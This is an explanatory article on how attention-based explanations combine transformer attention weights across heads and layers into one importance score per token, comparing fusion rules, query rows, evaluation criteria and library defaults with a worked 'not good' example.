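# Combining attention across layers and heads into one importance score per token

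## From many attention matrices to one score per token

An attention-based explanation uses a model's attention weights to score how important each token (a word or word fragment) in a text is to the model's output. The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For a single text, a transformer produces a table of attention weights in every attention head of every layer, which can mean hundreds of tables. A person who wants to know why a classifier labelled a film review negative needs a single list with one score per token. There are many ways to combine the tables into that list, and they can rank different words highest.

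*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation model and suggested, as a side benefit, that attention could make models more interpretable, since individual heads seemed to learn different tasks. Attention weights also take little extra computation to obtain, because the model already computes them to produce its output. Researchers still dispute whether the weights explain a prediction at all.

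### How a transformer produces attention weights

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and outputs one vector per token. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

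Inside a layer, several attention heads run in parallel. Each head turns every token's vector into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value, by means of projections that the model learned in training. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j, and a large product marks a close match. It divides the products by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. This leaves positive weights that sum to 1. With the queries of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys as the rows of K, the whole operation is

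A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where the softmax works on each row separately. The division by √d keeps the products from growing with the length of the vectors; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large products would leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

The result A is the *attention matrix* of that head, with n rows and n columns for n tokens. Row i holds the weights the head uses to update token i, and column j holds the weight that token j receives in each of these updates. Every row sums to 1, but the columns don't have to.

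The head's output for token i is an average of all the value vectors, weighted by row i of the attention matrix. The layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. An attention matrix therefore records how much weight each value vector gets, but not what the vectors contain or what later matrices do with them.

A *residual connection* adds the layer's input to the output of the attention step. A token therefore keeps part of its own earlier representation even if its row in the attention matrix puts zero weight on the token itself. The attention matrix does not include this connection. After the first layer, the vector at a word's position is already a blend of that word and others, so a weight in layer 2 or layer 12 is a weight on a position, and reading it as a weight on the word at that position is an assumption.

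The position from which the model takes its answer also matters. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is an encoder that reads the whole text at once, so every token can attend to every other. It puts a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input, and in classification tasks the final vector at this position feeds the classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the same arrangement and adds that using only the [CLS] vector discards useful information held by other tokens and intermediate layers. Models that generate text work from left to right. A mask sets the attention weight of all later tokens to zero, and the model predicts each new token from the position just before it.

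### How much the explanation leaves out

A model with L layers and H heads per layer gives L × H × n × n attention weights for a text of n tokens, which the explanation must reduce to n scores. BERT-base (Devlin et al.) has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a text of 50 tokens yields 12 × 12 × 50 × 50 = 360,000 weights for 50 scores. The number of weights grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 500 tokens yields 36 million weights for 500 scores.

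Most of the reduction comes from reading a single row of each matrix. Using only the [CLS] row still leaves 144 candidate weights for each token in the 50-token text, one from each head, and these can differ widely.

The same problem appears in a small sentiment classifier with two layers and two heads per layer that reads the three tokens [CLS], "not" and "good". The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each cell is one row of an attention matrix, with the weights on [CLS], "not" and "good" in that order.

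| Matrix | Row of [CLS] | Row of "not" | Row of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head a | .2 .6 .2 | .1 .6 .3 | .1 .7 .2 |
| Layer 1, head b | .2 .2 .6 | .1 .2 .7 | .1 .5 .4 |
| Layer 1, mean of heads | .2 .4 .4 | .1 .4 .5 | .1 .6 .3 |
| Layer 2, head a | .7 .1 .2 | .2 .4 .4 | .6 .2 .2 |
| Layer 2, head b | .1 .1 .8 | .2 .4 .4 | .2 .2 .6 |
| Layer 2, mean of heads | .4 .1 .5 | .2 .4 .4 | .4 .2 .4 |

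The four heads contain 36 weights, but the explanation needs only three scores, one per token. In layer 1, head a updates [CLS] mostly from "not", and head b mostly from "good". Averaging the heads gives .2 for [CLS] and .4 for each word, which no longer shows that the heads disagree. When layer 2 updates [CLS], head a puts .7 of the weight on [CLS] itself, head b puts .8 on "good", and both put .1 on "not". However, the layer 1 mean for "good" has .6 on "not", so the vector that layer 2 reads at the position of "good" may already carry much of the information from "not". Someone who looked only at layer 2 would overlook this and conclude that "not" hardly counts.

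### Four decisions

*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to combine the heads within each layer, combine the resulting matrices across layers, and extract one list of scores from the final matrix. Each step requires a decision, and how to scale the scores is a fourth. Every method involves all four, even if its description omits one.

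The **query row** is the row of the attention matrix that a method uses as the explanation. For a classifier with a [CLS] token, this is usually the [CLS] row, because the classification layer takes only that position as input. Some methods average all the rows instead. Mylonas and colleagues also try the [CLS] column, which holds the attention that [CLS] receives, and the largest value in each column. A model that generates text has a row for every generated token, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) averages over these tokens. To score a sentence of the input instead of a token, it adds up the weights of the tokens in that sentence.

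**Combining heads.** *Head fusion* turns the heads of a layer into one matrix or row, most commonly by taking their mean, but sometimes their maximum. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) point out in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* that these two rules can lead to very different explanations of the same prediction. A method can also use a single head or weight each head separately.

**Combining layers.** Many methods keep only the last layer. Others average all layers, or multiply their matrices to follow information from one layer to the next. A method that averages gets the same result whether it takes the [CLS] row before or after combining the matrices. The order matters for multiplication, because the [CLS] row of a product of two layers depends on every row of the lower layer's matrix, including the rows of "not" and "good".

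The scores usually have to be normalised into a *saliency distribution*, a list of non-negative numbers that sums to 1. Averages of attention rows already have this property, but taking maxima loses it. In layer 1 of the example, the larger of the two heads' weights in the [CLS] row is .2 for [CLS], .6 for "not" and .6 for "good". These sum to 1.4, so one must choose whether to rescale them. That choice includes how to treat [CLS] and other tokens that attract much attention but carry little content. Lopardo and colleagues also note that non-negative weights cannot separate words that support a prediction from words that count against it. In "not good", that is the difference between the two words. Mylonas and colleagues therefore also experiment with the raw products from before the softmax, which can be negative.

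Many of the simpler methods fit one formula. Let r be the query row and A(ℓ,h) the attention matrix of head h in layer ℓ. The score of token j is then

s(j) = Σ c(ℓ,h) · A(ℓ,h)[r, j]

with the sum running over all layers and heads. Averaging every head of every layer means setting each coefficient c(ℓ,h) to 1/(L × H). Using the mean of the last layer means setting the coefficients to 1/H there and to zero everywhere else. If the coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, the scores form a saliency distribution without further work. Seen this way, the choice of heads and the choice of layers are a single choice of L × H numbers, and a method can learn those numbers instead of fixing them in advance. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, do so with a variant that combines the raw products and applies the softmax at the end. Their reason is that a transformer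 can have hundreds or thousands of heads, too many to choose among by intuition. Maxima and products of layers fall outside the formula.

Mylonas and colleagues consider three ways to combine heads (averaging them, multiplying them or selecting one), the same three for layers, and four ways to extract one score per token from the final matrix. This gives (2 + H) × (2 + L) × 4 possible explanations for a model with L layers of H heads each, or 784 per prediction for BERT-base. The researchers set out to learn which combination works best but found no clear winner, so they built a method that searches for the best one for each text.

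Many researchers do not report how they combine heads and layers. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews studies from January 2020 to early 2024 that explain attention-based models with several kinds of input, and it calls the aggregation of heads and layers a major issue. Analysing only the final layer was among the most common practices. One study in the review displayed last-layer attention for a model that detects depression from patient records, but did not specify how it had combined the heads. Another used "top attention scores" to explain the assignment of diagnosis codes without describing how to calculate them. Readers of such studies cannot tell whether a highlighted word reflects all the heads or just one that looked convincing.

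### Three ways to judge the result

Explanation methods often give different results, so choosing among them requires a criterion. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared the top 10 per cent of tokens that different methods select in sentiment analysis. Attention's selection had a 15 to 30 per cent overlap with that of each of six established alternatives, compared with 10 per cent for a random selection. Three criteria with different requirements are in common use.

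*Faithfulness* is how well the scores match what the model did. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Nobody can observe that process directly, so most tests remove tokens and see how the output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the *top-k drop*, which is how far the log-probability of the original output falls after deleting the k tokens or passages with the highest scores.

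top-k drop = log p(output | full input) − log p(output | input without the top k)

Suppose the classifier in the example gives "negative" a probability of .9 for the full text, .1 without "not", and .6 without "good" (again invented numbers). With k = 1, an explanation that ranks "not" first scores log(.9/.1), about 2.2 in natural logarithms, and one that ranks "good" first scores log(.9/.6), about 0.4. The [CLS] row of head a in layer 1 ranks "not" first and the last-layer mean ranks "good" first, so they would receive different scores even though both come from the same run of the same model.

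The top-k drop tests only the highest-scoring passages. To test the rest, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also delete random sets of passages, predict the effect of each deletion from the sum of the scores, and check whether the predicted and actual effects fall in the same order. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measure the top-k drop in probability instead of log-probability and call it comprehensiveness.

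All such tests have a weakness, which Pruthi and colleagues raise against *ERASER*: a text with words removed may be unlike the training data, so a change in the model's output may reflect the damage to the text as much as the importance of the words. Jacovi and Goldberg identify another difficulty, which is that any list of token scores implicitly assumes each token contributes independently of the others. "Not good" violates this assumption because "not" reverses the effect of "good". They expect no method to be perfectly faithful and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment. The field has still not settled on a standard test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models because the available proxies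 rest on different assumptions.

*Plausibility* is how well the scores match the words that people consider to be the reasons. The *ERASER* datasets include passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the correct label. Since the marks are yes or no and the scores are continuous, comparing them requires either a cut-off or a measure that works without one. Fernandes and colleagues report the AUC (area under the curve), which takes all cut-offs into account. The standard AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores would average 0.5. If an annotator marks only "not" in the example, the [CLS] row of head a in layer 1 has an AUC of 1, the layer 1 mean has 0.75, and the layer 2 mean has 0. DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall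 curve.

A high AUC is not evidence of faithfulness. The annotators have never seen how the model works internally, and a model may reach the right label for a reason that no person would give. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, since they would need no explanation if they already understood the model. In their example of a judge who relies on a model to predict reoffending, the worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the model.

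*Simulability* is the help that explanations give to somebody who tries to predict the model. Pruthi and colleagues compare the model to an admissions committee and the person studying it to a future applicant who reads old files and their outcomes. If the committee's comments are worth anything, applicants who have read them should predict new decisions better than applicants who have seen only the outcomes. In the experiments the applicant is usually a second model, the *student*, which learns to imitate the first, the *teacher*. The measure is the share of unseen texts on which the two give the same label:

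simulability = average over test texts of [1 if student(x) = teacher(x), otherwise 0]

The figure is meaningful only when compared with that of a student trained without explanations. Pruthi and colleagues show the student explanations during training but withhold them during testing, because an explanation could otherwise reveal the answer, for example by highlighting the first word for every negative label and the second word for every positive one.

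Results depend on the student and on how the explanations are used to train it. One method Pruthi and colleagues use penalizes the student during training when its attention differs from the teacher's explanation. This requires the student's attention to be a single distribution over tokens. For students with many heads, they average the last layer's [CLS] row over the heads, so the test of the explanation includes its own aggregation rule.

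## Choosing the row to read and combining the heads of one layer

The row to read depends on which token's vector the model uses to produce its output.

### Which row to read

For a classifier that reads only [CLS], the [CLS] row is the natural choice. Lopardo and colleagues analyse a classifier with a single attention layer, where no other row affects the prediction. In a deeper model, this is true only of the last layer. The other rows in lower layers affect the prediction by shaping the vectors that [CLS] reads later.

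Some classifiers instead average the final vectors of all n tokens (mean pooling), so every row of the last layer counts equally. Leaving aside the residual connection and the feed-forward network, a head gives token i the vector Σⱼ A[i, j] vⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. The average over all tokens is

(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j] vⱼ = Σⱼ āⱼ vⱼ, with āⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ A[i, j]

For a classifier that averages over n tokens, the mean of all the rows is the right choice because it gives the weights āⱼ. The [CLS] row would cover only one of those tokens.

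In the "not good" example, the mean of the two heads in layer 2 gives these scores:

| Reading | [CLS] | "not" | "good" | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] row | .40 | .10 | .50 | How much does [CLS] draw on each token? |
| Mean of all rows | .33 | .23 | .43 | How much do all tokens, on average, draw on each token? |
| [CLS] column | .40 | .20 | .40 | How much does each token draw on [CLS]? |
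| Largest value in each column | .40 | .40 | .50 | What is the most that any token draws on this one? |

Averaging all the rows more than doubles the score of "not" compared with the [CLS] row. If the classifier uses only [CLS], the increase comes from rows that don't affect the label, even if a reader finds the higher score more convincing.

The sum of column j is the total attention that token j receives. Dividing it by n gives āⱼ, so column totals and the mean of all rows always rank the tokens in the same order. The [CLS] column shows how much each word attends to [CLS], whereas the classifier depends on how much [CLS] attends to the words. The column's entries sum to .4 in layer 1 and, by coincidence, to 1 in layer 2.

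Column totals are especially misleading in models that generate text from left to right. Suppose that in a three-token text, a head spreads each token's attention evenly over the tokens the mask lets it see. The rows are (1, 0, 0), (.5, .5, 0) and (.33, .33, .33), and the columns add up to 1.83, .83 and .33. The first token appears more than five times as important as the last, although each row weights all its visible tokens equally. Dividing each column total by the number of tokens that can attend to that position gives .61, .42 and .33, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

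The row to read for a generated token is the row of the position just before it. If a model has written "The film was" and continues with "bad", it uses the row of "was" to choose "bad", and then uses the row of "bad" to choose the next token. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, distinguish the two positions in their notation. They exclude rows in which the translated word they are studying is already an input, because the model has chosen the word by then.

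Most answers have several tokens, and the usual solution is to average their rows. The average shows which inputs the whole answer draws on, but it can hide the source of one decisive word. Maka and colleagues note that often only a few words in a translation, such as pronouns, depend on earlier sentences. If a ten-token translation contains one pronoun whose row puts .5 on the relevant noun, and the other nine rows put .02 on it, the average is only .068. Someone who wants to explain the pronoun should read only its row. When a phrase or its cue has several tokens, Maka and colleagues take the largest value over all pairs of tokens instead of the average, though they do this with gradients rather than attention weights.

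### Mean, maximum, minimum or a single head

Once the row is fixed, each head of the layer supplies its own version of it. For the [CLS] row of layer 2, the common rules give:

| Rule | [CLS] | "not" | "good" | Sum | "good" after dropping [CLS] and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | .4 | .1 | .5 | 1.0 | .833 |
| Maximum | .7 | .1 | .8 | 1.6 | .889 |
| Minimum | .1 | .1 | .2 | .4 | .667 |
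| Head a only | .7 | .1 | .2 | 1.0 | .667 |
| Head b only | .1 | .1 | .8 | 1.0 | .889 |

All five rank "good" above "not", but by different margins. Before [CLS] is dropped, head a alone would put [CLS] first.

The mean weights all heads equally, which dilutes an informative head when there are many others. In a layer of 12 heads, for example, one head might put .85 on "not" and .1 on a comma, while the other 11 put .02 on "not" and .1 on the comma. The mean is then .089 for "not" and .1 for the comma, so the comma ranks higher.

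The maximum would rank "not" far ahead, at .85 against .1. Using it means treating a high weight in any head as meaningful. If the unusual head had put its .85 on the comma for no useful reason, the maximum would have ranked the comma first by the same margin. This is more likely in layers with more heads. The maximum also combines weights from different heads. In the table, the .7 comes from head a and the .8 from head b, and no head produced a row with both.

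The minimum gives each token the lowest weight it receives from any head, so a single head can pull a token's score down. In the layer of 12 heads, "not" would score .02 and the comma .1. The minimum suits a layer in which the heads do roughly the same job and differ by noise. If the heads do different jobs, it discards the weights specific to those jobs and favours tokens that every head attends to a little.

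The mean, maximum and minimum all give "not" and "good" equal scores in layer 1, so none of them preserves the disagreement between that layer's heads.

Using one head avoids the problem but requires a way to choose it. The attention weights alone don't show which head is informative, so a researcher needs labels, such as texts in which annotators have marked the evidence. The researcher should then test the chosen head on other texts, since the best of 12 heads on a small sample may have scored highest by chance. A weighted average of the heads is a compromise between the mean and a single head, and the weight for each head can come from training or from gradients.

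### How much heads differ

The best rule depends on whether the heads of a layer do similar or different work. Lopardo and colleagues plot six heads of a small text classifier for one document, and each concentrates on different parts of it. Work on larger models has found more specific roles. Clark and colleagues (2019) found heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to the people they refer to ("her" to "lawyer"), as described by Kadem and Zheng (2026) in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

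A head can have a recognisable role without being important to the output. According to the same review, Michel and colleagues (2019) removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance. In Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer's (2020) account, a BERT head's attention shows its local behaviour, meaning which positions it reads, but not how its output depends on the original words. They use gradients to measure that dependence.

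Maka and colleagues tested the connection between attention and performance on newer models. Their task is translation in which the right word depends on an earlier sentence. German, for example, has three words for "it", chosen by the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. A model receives several translations that differ in one word, and is correct if it assigns the highest probability to the right one. The experiments cover four models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters (two sizes of EuroLLM, plus Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3). They test 50 combinations of model, target language (German, French, Polish or Russian) and phenomenon, such as gender, formality or auxiliary verbs.

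The researchers force one head at a time to put a fixed share C of a row's attention, usually .99, on the relevant cue and measure the change in accuracy. They leave the other tokens' pre-softmax scores unchanged, so those tokens' shares of the remaining attention keep the same proportions. If head a in layer 2 of the example had to put .99 on "not", its [CLS] row would change from (.7, .1, .2) to about (.008, .99, .002). Testing every head for every pair of words would take thousands of runs, so for most combinations the researchers use gradients to pick the most promising 3 per cent of cases, then add the 0.3 per cent with the highest average attention.

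Given one sentence of context, the smaller EuroLLM model chose the right German pronoun in 83.14 per cent of cases. Forcing a single head to attend to the cue raised this by up to 3.58 percentage points, depending on the head. For one head other than the best, forcing raised accuracy by 2.84 points, and training the head to attend more to the cue raised it by nearly as much, 2.72 points.

However, many heads that already attended strongly to the cue brought no improvement. These heads may already have been contributing as much as they could, in which case accuracy should fall when their attention to the cue drops below its normal level. Maka and colleagues tested this with two of these heads in the smaller EuroLLM model, setting C to values from .01 to .99. Accuracy did not rise significantly when attention was above its normal level, and it did not fall significantly when attention was below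 that level, even when the cue received almost none.

The researchers suspect that other heads perform the same function, and point to a neighbouring head that attends to a similar pair of positions. This limits what the experiment can prove, because a head that the model can do without may still have contributed to the prediction. Kadem and Zheng explain that if two heads perform the same function, removing either one has little effect but removing both can have a large one. The results for formality and inflection were not statistically significant, so most of the evidence comes from gender and auxiliary verbs. Even so, the finding is evidence against using a head's average attention to measure its importance, as one would by picking the head that attends most to the expected word.

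The heads that respond also vary with the task. For gender, Maka and colleagues found that the heads with high average attention to the cue overlapped heavily between languages, but the heads that raised accuracy when forced to attend to it overlapped much less. However, a few "general-purpose" heads improved performance across several phenomena and languages. A head chosen on one dataset may therefore work on another, but its attention pattern alone is not enough to predict this.

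A head's attention to a token can also differ from its effect on the answer, because the effect depends on what the head does with the token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the model must infer the answer, "Yuki", from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts .30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki". Another puts only .08 there and raises the score by 1.3. Averaging the two heads gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of .19, most of it from the head with almost no effect.

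To test whether this matters in practice, Gema and colleagues rank heads in two ways. One ranking uses only the attention on the relevant passage, compared with attention elsewhere. The other uses the head's contribution to the answer's score, measured over the same positions. They then disable the top 50 heads in each ranking by replacing their queries with an average query, and use ROUGE-L to measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. On Qwen3-8B, the overlap falls from .401 to .148 with the attention ranking and to zero with the contribution ranking. On Qwen3-32B, the overlap after disabling the heads is .346 and .077, respectively.

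The advantage does not hold for every model. The two rankings performed similarly on two of the six models, and on Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by the attention ranking did more damage, leaving an overlap of .118 against .369 for the other ranking. Disabling random heads on Qwen3-8B left the overlap between .358 and .402, so attention does carry information about which heads matter, but it is less reliable than a measure that includes what the head passes on.

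### Software defaults

Many users never choose a fusion rule, because their software has a default. Inseq (2021), for example, is an open-source library for explaining models that generate text. Its attention method collects the weights of every layer and head, and a separate step combines them. According to the current documentation, this step averages over all heads and all layers by default. The code also rescales the scores by default, and a user who supplies a single index gets that head or layer instead of an average.

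Inseq's earlier default, in version 0.3.3, was to average all heads in the final layer, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, a copy of the library's release notes. Version 0.5.0 moved the combination of weights to the separate step. For the [CLS] row of the example, the old rule gives (.4, .1, .5) and the current one gives (.3, .25, .45). After dropping [CLS], the share of "good" falls from .833 to .643, even though the model and the text are the same.

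The order of operations has also changed. An example in the notes for version 0.3.3 averages each head over several layers, then takes the maximum over heads. Inseq's *basic_attention.py* (2021), an early version of the code, uses the same order and reads the last row, which is for the current generation step. Averaging over layers first pairs head 1 of one layer with head 1 of the next, although heads in different layers share only their number. In the example, this gives "good" a score of .7. Swapping the names of heads a and b in layer 2 lowers the score to .5, even though it doesn't change the model. The current code avoids this by combining the heads within each layer first. If both steps take means, the order makes no difference.

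Other packages use a different default rule. OpenXAIProject's *AttentionRollout*, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, can take the minimum, maximum or mean over heads and uses the minimum by default. It also discards a share of the attention values, 0.9 unless the user changes it. Readers therefore cannot tell which explanation a study showed if it gives only the name of its software, without the version and settings.

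## Using only the last layer, or averaging all layers

After head fusion there is still one query row for every layer, 12 of them in BERT-base. The two most common ways to turn these into a single row are to keep only the last one and to average them all. If both rules average the heads, the formulas are

last-layer mean: s(j) = (1/H) Σₕ A(L,h)[r, j]

all-layer mean: s(j) = (1/(L × H)) Σ_ℓ Σₕ A(ℓ,h)[r, j]

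Neither rule needs labels, gradients or training. Inseq used only the last layer by default in the past, and now averages all layers. In the "not good" example, "good" gets .833 of the two words' combined weight when only the last layer is used, and .643 when all layers are averaged.

### The last layer

The last layer's attention step is the last point where the [CLS] vector takes in information from other positions, since the feed-forward network and the classification layer then work on that vector alone. Later layers also seem to hold more of the information that matters to the task. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, cite a survey of 150 papers on BERT, which concluded that the lower layers hold the most information about word order, the middle layers contain syntax, and the final layers are the most task-specific. They argue that explanations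 should draw on the later layers and ignore earlier information that may be irrelevant to the prediction.

The vectors that the last layer reads already blend many tokens, so Hou and Castanon divide each later-layer position's score among the input's tokens. To do this, they pass the position's vector through BERT's language-modelling head, which predicts masked words, and use the probabilities it gives to those tokens. The resulting scores, which come from gradients instead of attention, outperformed competing methods in tests that remove or add the highest-scoring words. This supports using later layers with a correction that the last-layer mean does not make.

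How serious the problem is depends on how much of its own token each position retains. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this in BERT-base with 408 sentences containing 21,723 tokens. They trained a function to map the vector at each position back to the original token vector, then checked whether the result was closer to the correct token than to any other in the sentence. It usually was, though less reliably in later layers. Using gradients, they also found that a token's contribution to the vector at its own position falls steadily with depth but typically remains larger than that of any other single token. Even so, it can be a small share of the total. For example, a token could supply 15 per cent of the vector at its position while 49 others together supply the rest.

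The amount of mixing also depends on the training task. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) reports that the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" blend across the layers of models that translate or predict text, but become easier to tell apart in a model that, like BERT, predicts masked words. Results for BERT may therefore understate the problem in models that generate text.

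The last layer can also favour punctuation. Brunner and colleagues describe earlier findings by Clark and colleagues (2019) that in BERT, [CLS] attracts more attention in early layers, the separator token [SEP] in middle layers, and full stops and commas in deep layers. Their own analysis suggests that the sharp peak of attention on punctuation in layers 10 to 12 is irrelevant to the model's output. A comma can therefore rank highly in the last-layer mean without much influence on the prediction.

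Newer work has not settled whether the last layer is a good choice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, trained base and large versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa to recognise biased news sentences. They compared last-layer [CLS] attention with attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' attention matrices, and with last-layer attention multiplied by its gradient. They judged the methods on plausibility, using the words that expert annotators had marked as biased. No method was consistently best across the models. The researchers warn that last-layer attention ignores how information travels through earlier layers and may overweight tokens that are prominent only in the final layer.

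Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of these models with a penalty for any difference between the last-layer [CLS] row and the experts' marks. The penalty had only a modest effect on sentence classification, improving some models and slightly worsening others. Reading the last layer of such a model makes sense because training shaped that row directly. But any agreement with human annotators is then partly a product of the training, so it is not independent evidence that the model relies on the marked words.

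For other models, the last-layer mean is a defensible measure of which positions the final vector draws on in the last attention step. Using it to claim that particular words caused the prediction also requires separate evidence that those positions still mostly represent their own words.

### The average of all layers

Averaging all layers includes the early ones, where the vector at each position still resembles its token. In layer 1, a weight on the position of "not" is a weight on "not" itself. The [CLS] row in that layer gives each of the two words a weight of .4, so "not" scores higher in the all-layer mean than in the last-layer mean.

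The average ignores that each layer works on the output of the one before. Suppose the layer 1 row of "good" in the example changed from (.1, .6, .3) to (.1, 0, .9). Much less information from "not" would then reach [CLS] through "good", but the all-layer mean would still be (.3, .25, .45), because it uses only the [CLS] rows. Swapping the two layers' matrices would not change the mean either. Brunner and colleagues similarly criticise methods that sum the attention to a position over several layers, because the position may hold a different mixture of tokens in each layer.

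Giving all layers the same weight is also an assumption. In a 12-layer model, each layer contributes a twelfth of the score whether or not its attention affects the prediction. If the early layers attend mostly to [CLS] and the middle ones to [SEP], the average reflects both patterns, along with the last layer's tendency to attend to punctuation.

Depth causes problems for other methods too. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) tests whether the sign of a word's score matches the direction of its effect on the prediction. For almost all the explanation methods tested, mismatches on two sentiment datasets became more common as the number of layers increased. Plain attention weights are particularly prone to mismatches because they are never negative.

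The all-layer mean is a reasonable first look at a model when there are no labels for choosing among layers. It is also a useful baseline, since a more complicated method should beat it. It cannot show the route by which a word influenced the output.

### A comparison from 2022

Fernandes and colleagues tested both rules as baselines for a method that learns its head coefficients. They measured simulability for classifying IMDB film reviews, classifying CIFAR-100 images, and estimating the quality of machine translations. For the two classification tasks, simulability is the percentage of labels on which the student and teacher match. For translation, it is the correlation between their quality estimates. Each figure is the median of five students.

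| Task | Training examples | No explanations | All-layer mean | Last-layer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 500 | 81.72 | 83.00 | 80.91 |
| | 1,000 | 83.44 | 85.72 | 83.15 |
| | 2,000 | 84.84 | 90.08 | 91.47 |
| Images | 2,250 | 81.16 | 82.53 | 82.34 |
| | 4,500 | 84.02 | 84.81 | 84.65 |
| | 9,000 | 85.20 | 85.92 | 85.31 |
| Translation quality | 2,100 | .746 | .812 | .749 |
| | 4,200 | .772 | .819 | .772 |
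| | 8,400 | .789 | .847 | .780 |

The all-layer mean helped the student in every row. The last-layer mean beat it only on film reviews with 2,000 examples, and with 500 examples it left the student worse off than having no explanations. For images, the two rules performed similarly except at the largest training size. For translation, the last-layer mean made almost no difference at the two smaller sizes and hurt the student slightly at the largest.

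The explanations may not be the only cause of this. During training, the student learns to weight its own attention heads so that the result resembles the teacher's explanation. It could use every head in the all-layer condition, but Fernandes and colleagues restricted it to the heads of its last layer in the last-layer condition. The teacher for film reviews was a small model with 12 layers of 4 heads, so a student of the same design would have had 4 heads instead of 48. A poor result could mean that the last layer's attention is uninformative, or that the student had too few heads to learn from it.

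The advantage of averaging all layers in the translation task depended on a setting unrelated to the teacher's attention. In another experiment on this task, with 4,200 examples, Fernandes and colleagues varied the function that turns head coefficients into weights. With sparsemax, which can set some weights to exactly zero, the all-layer mean had the correlation of .819 shown in the table. With softmax, the correlation fell to .735, below both the last-layer mean (.770) and no explanations (.772). The teacher's all-layer mean is fixed and has no coefficients to learn, so the drop presumably comes from the student.

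The plausibility results avoid this problem because they compare the teacher's scores directly with human marks. On film reviews, the all-layer mean had an AUC of .68 and the last-layer mean .61. In the translation task, the all-layer mean scored .62 against .54 for words in the original sentence, and .59 against .50 for words in the translation, so the last-layer mean was at or near chance. These results are the study's clearest evidence for preferring the all-layer mean, though they measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the model.

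For their fixed rules, Fernandes and colleagues probably averaged attention's raw, pre-softmax products over all rows and heads and applied the softmax once at the end, which differs slightly from the formulas above. They do not state outright how these rules average the heads, but two details in the paper suggest this order. The appendix describes converting the raw products directly into a distribution, and the learned method starts out identical to the all-layer mean.

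For a single row, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the heads' weights, rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the last-layer scores would be (.35, .13, .52) instead of (.4, .1, .5), and the all-layer scores would be (.29, .24, .47) instead of (.3, .25, .45). The share of "good" in the two words' combined score would be .800 for the last layer and .667 for all layers. The differences are small here, but they grow when one head gives a token almost no weight, because a geometric mean falls sharply when any term is near zero.

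### Multiplying the layers token by token

An average can give a token a high score because of a few layers. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, instead look for tokens that receive strong attention throughout the model. Their Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) is for models that generate text, and it reads the row of the position just before each new token. In each layer ℓ it takes the largest weight that any head gives to input token j, here written m(ℓ, j), and multiplies the layers' values together:

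C(j) = Π_ℓ [α · m(ℓ, j) + (1 − α)]

The default value of α is .8, so no factor can be lower than .2. Before taking the maximum, MACS spreads any attention to previously generated tokens evenly over the input. It then converts each product to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the mean, so the final scores can be negative and do not form a saliency distribution.

The method multiplies each token's values separately instead of multiplying whole matrices as rollout does, so it cannot follow information from "not" through the position of "good" to [CLS]. Without the lower limit (α = 1), the [CLS] rows of the example give .2 × .7 = .14 for [CLS], .6 × .1 = .06 for "not" and .6 × .8 = .48 for "good", so "good" scores eight times as high as "not". With α = .8, the products are .27, .19 and .57, and "good" scores only three times as high as "not".

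Without the lower limit, a single layer could bring a token's score close to zero. Suppose a 12-layer model has two tokens. The first has a maximum weight of .9 in 11 layers and .001 in the other, and the second has .6 in every layer. With α = 1, the products are about .0003 and .0022, so the second token scores seven times as high as the first because of one layer. With α = .8, they are about .080 and .010, and the first token scores eight times as high as the second.

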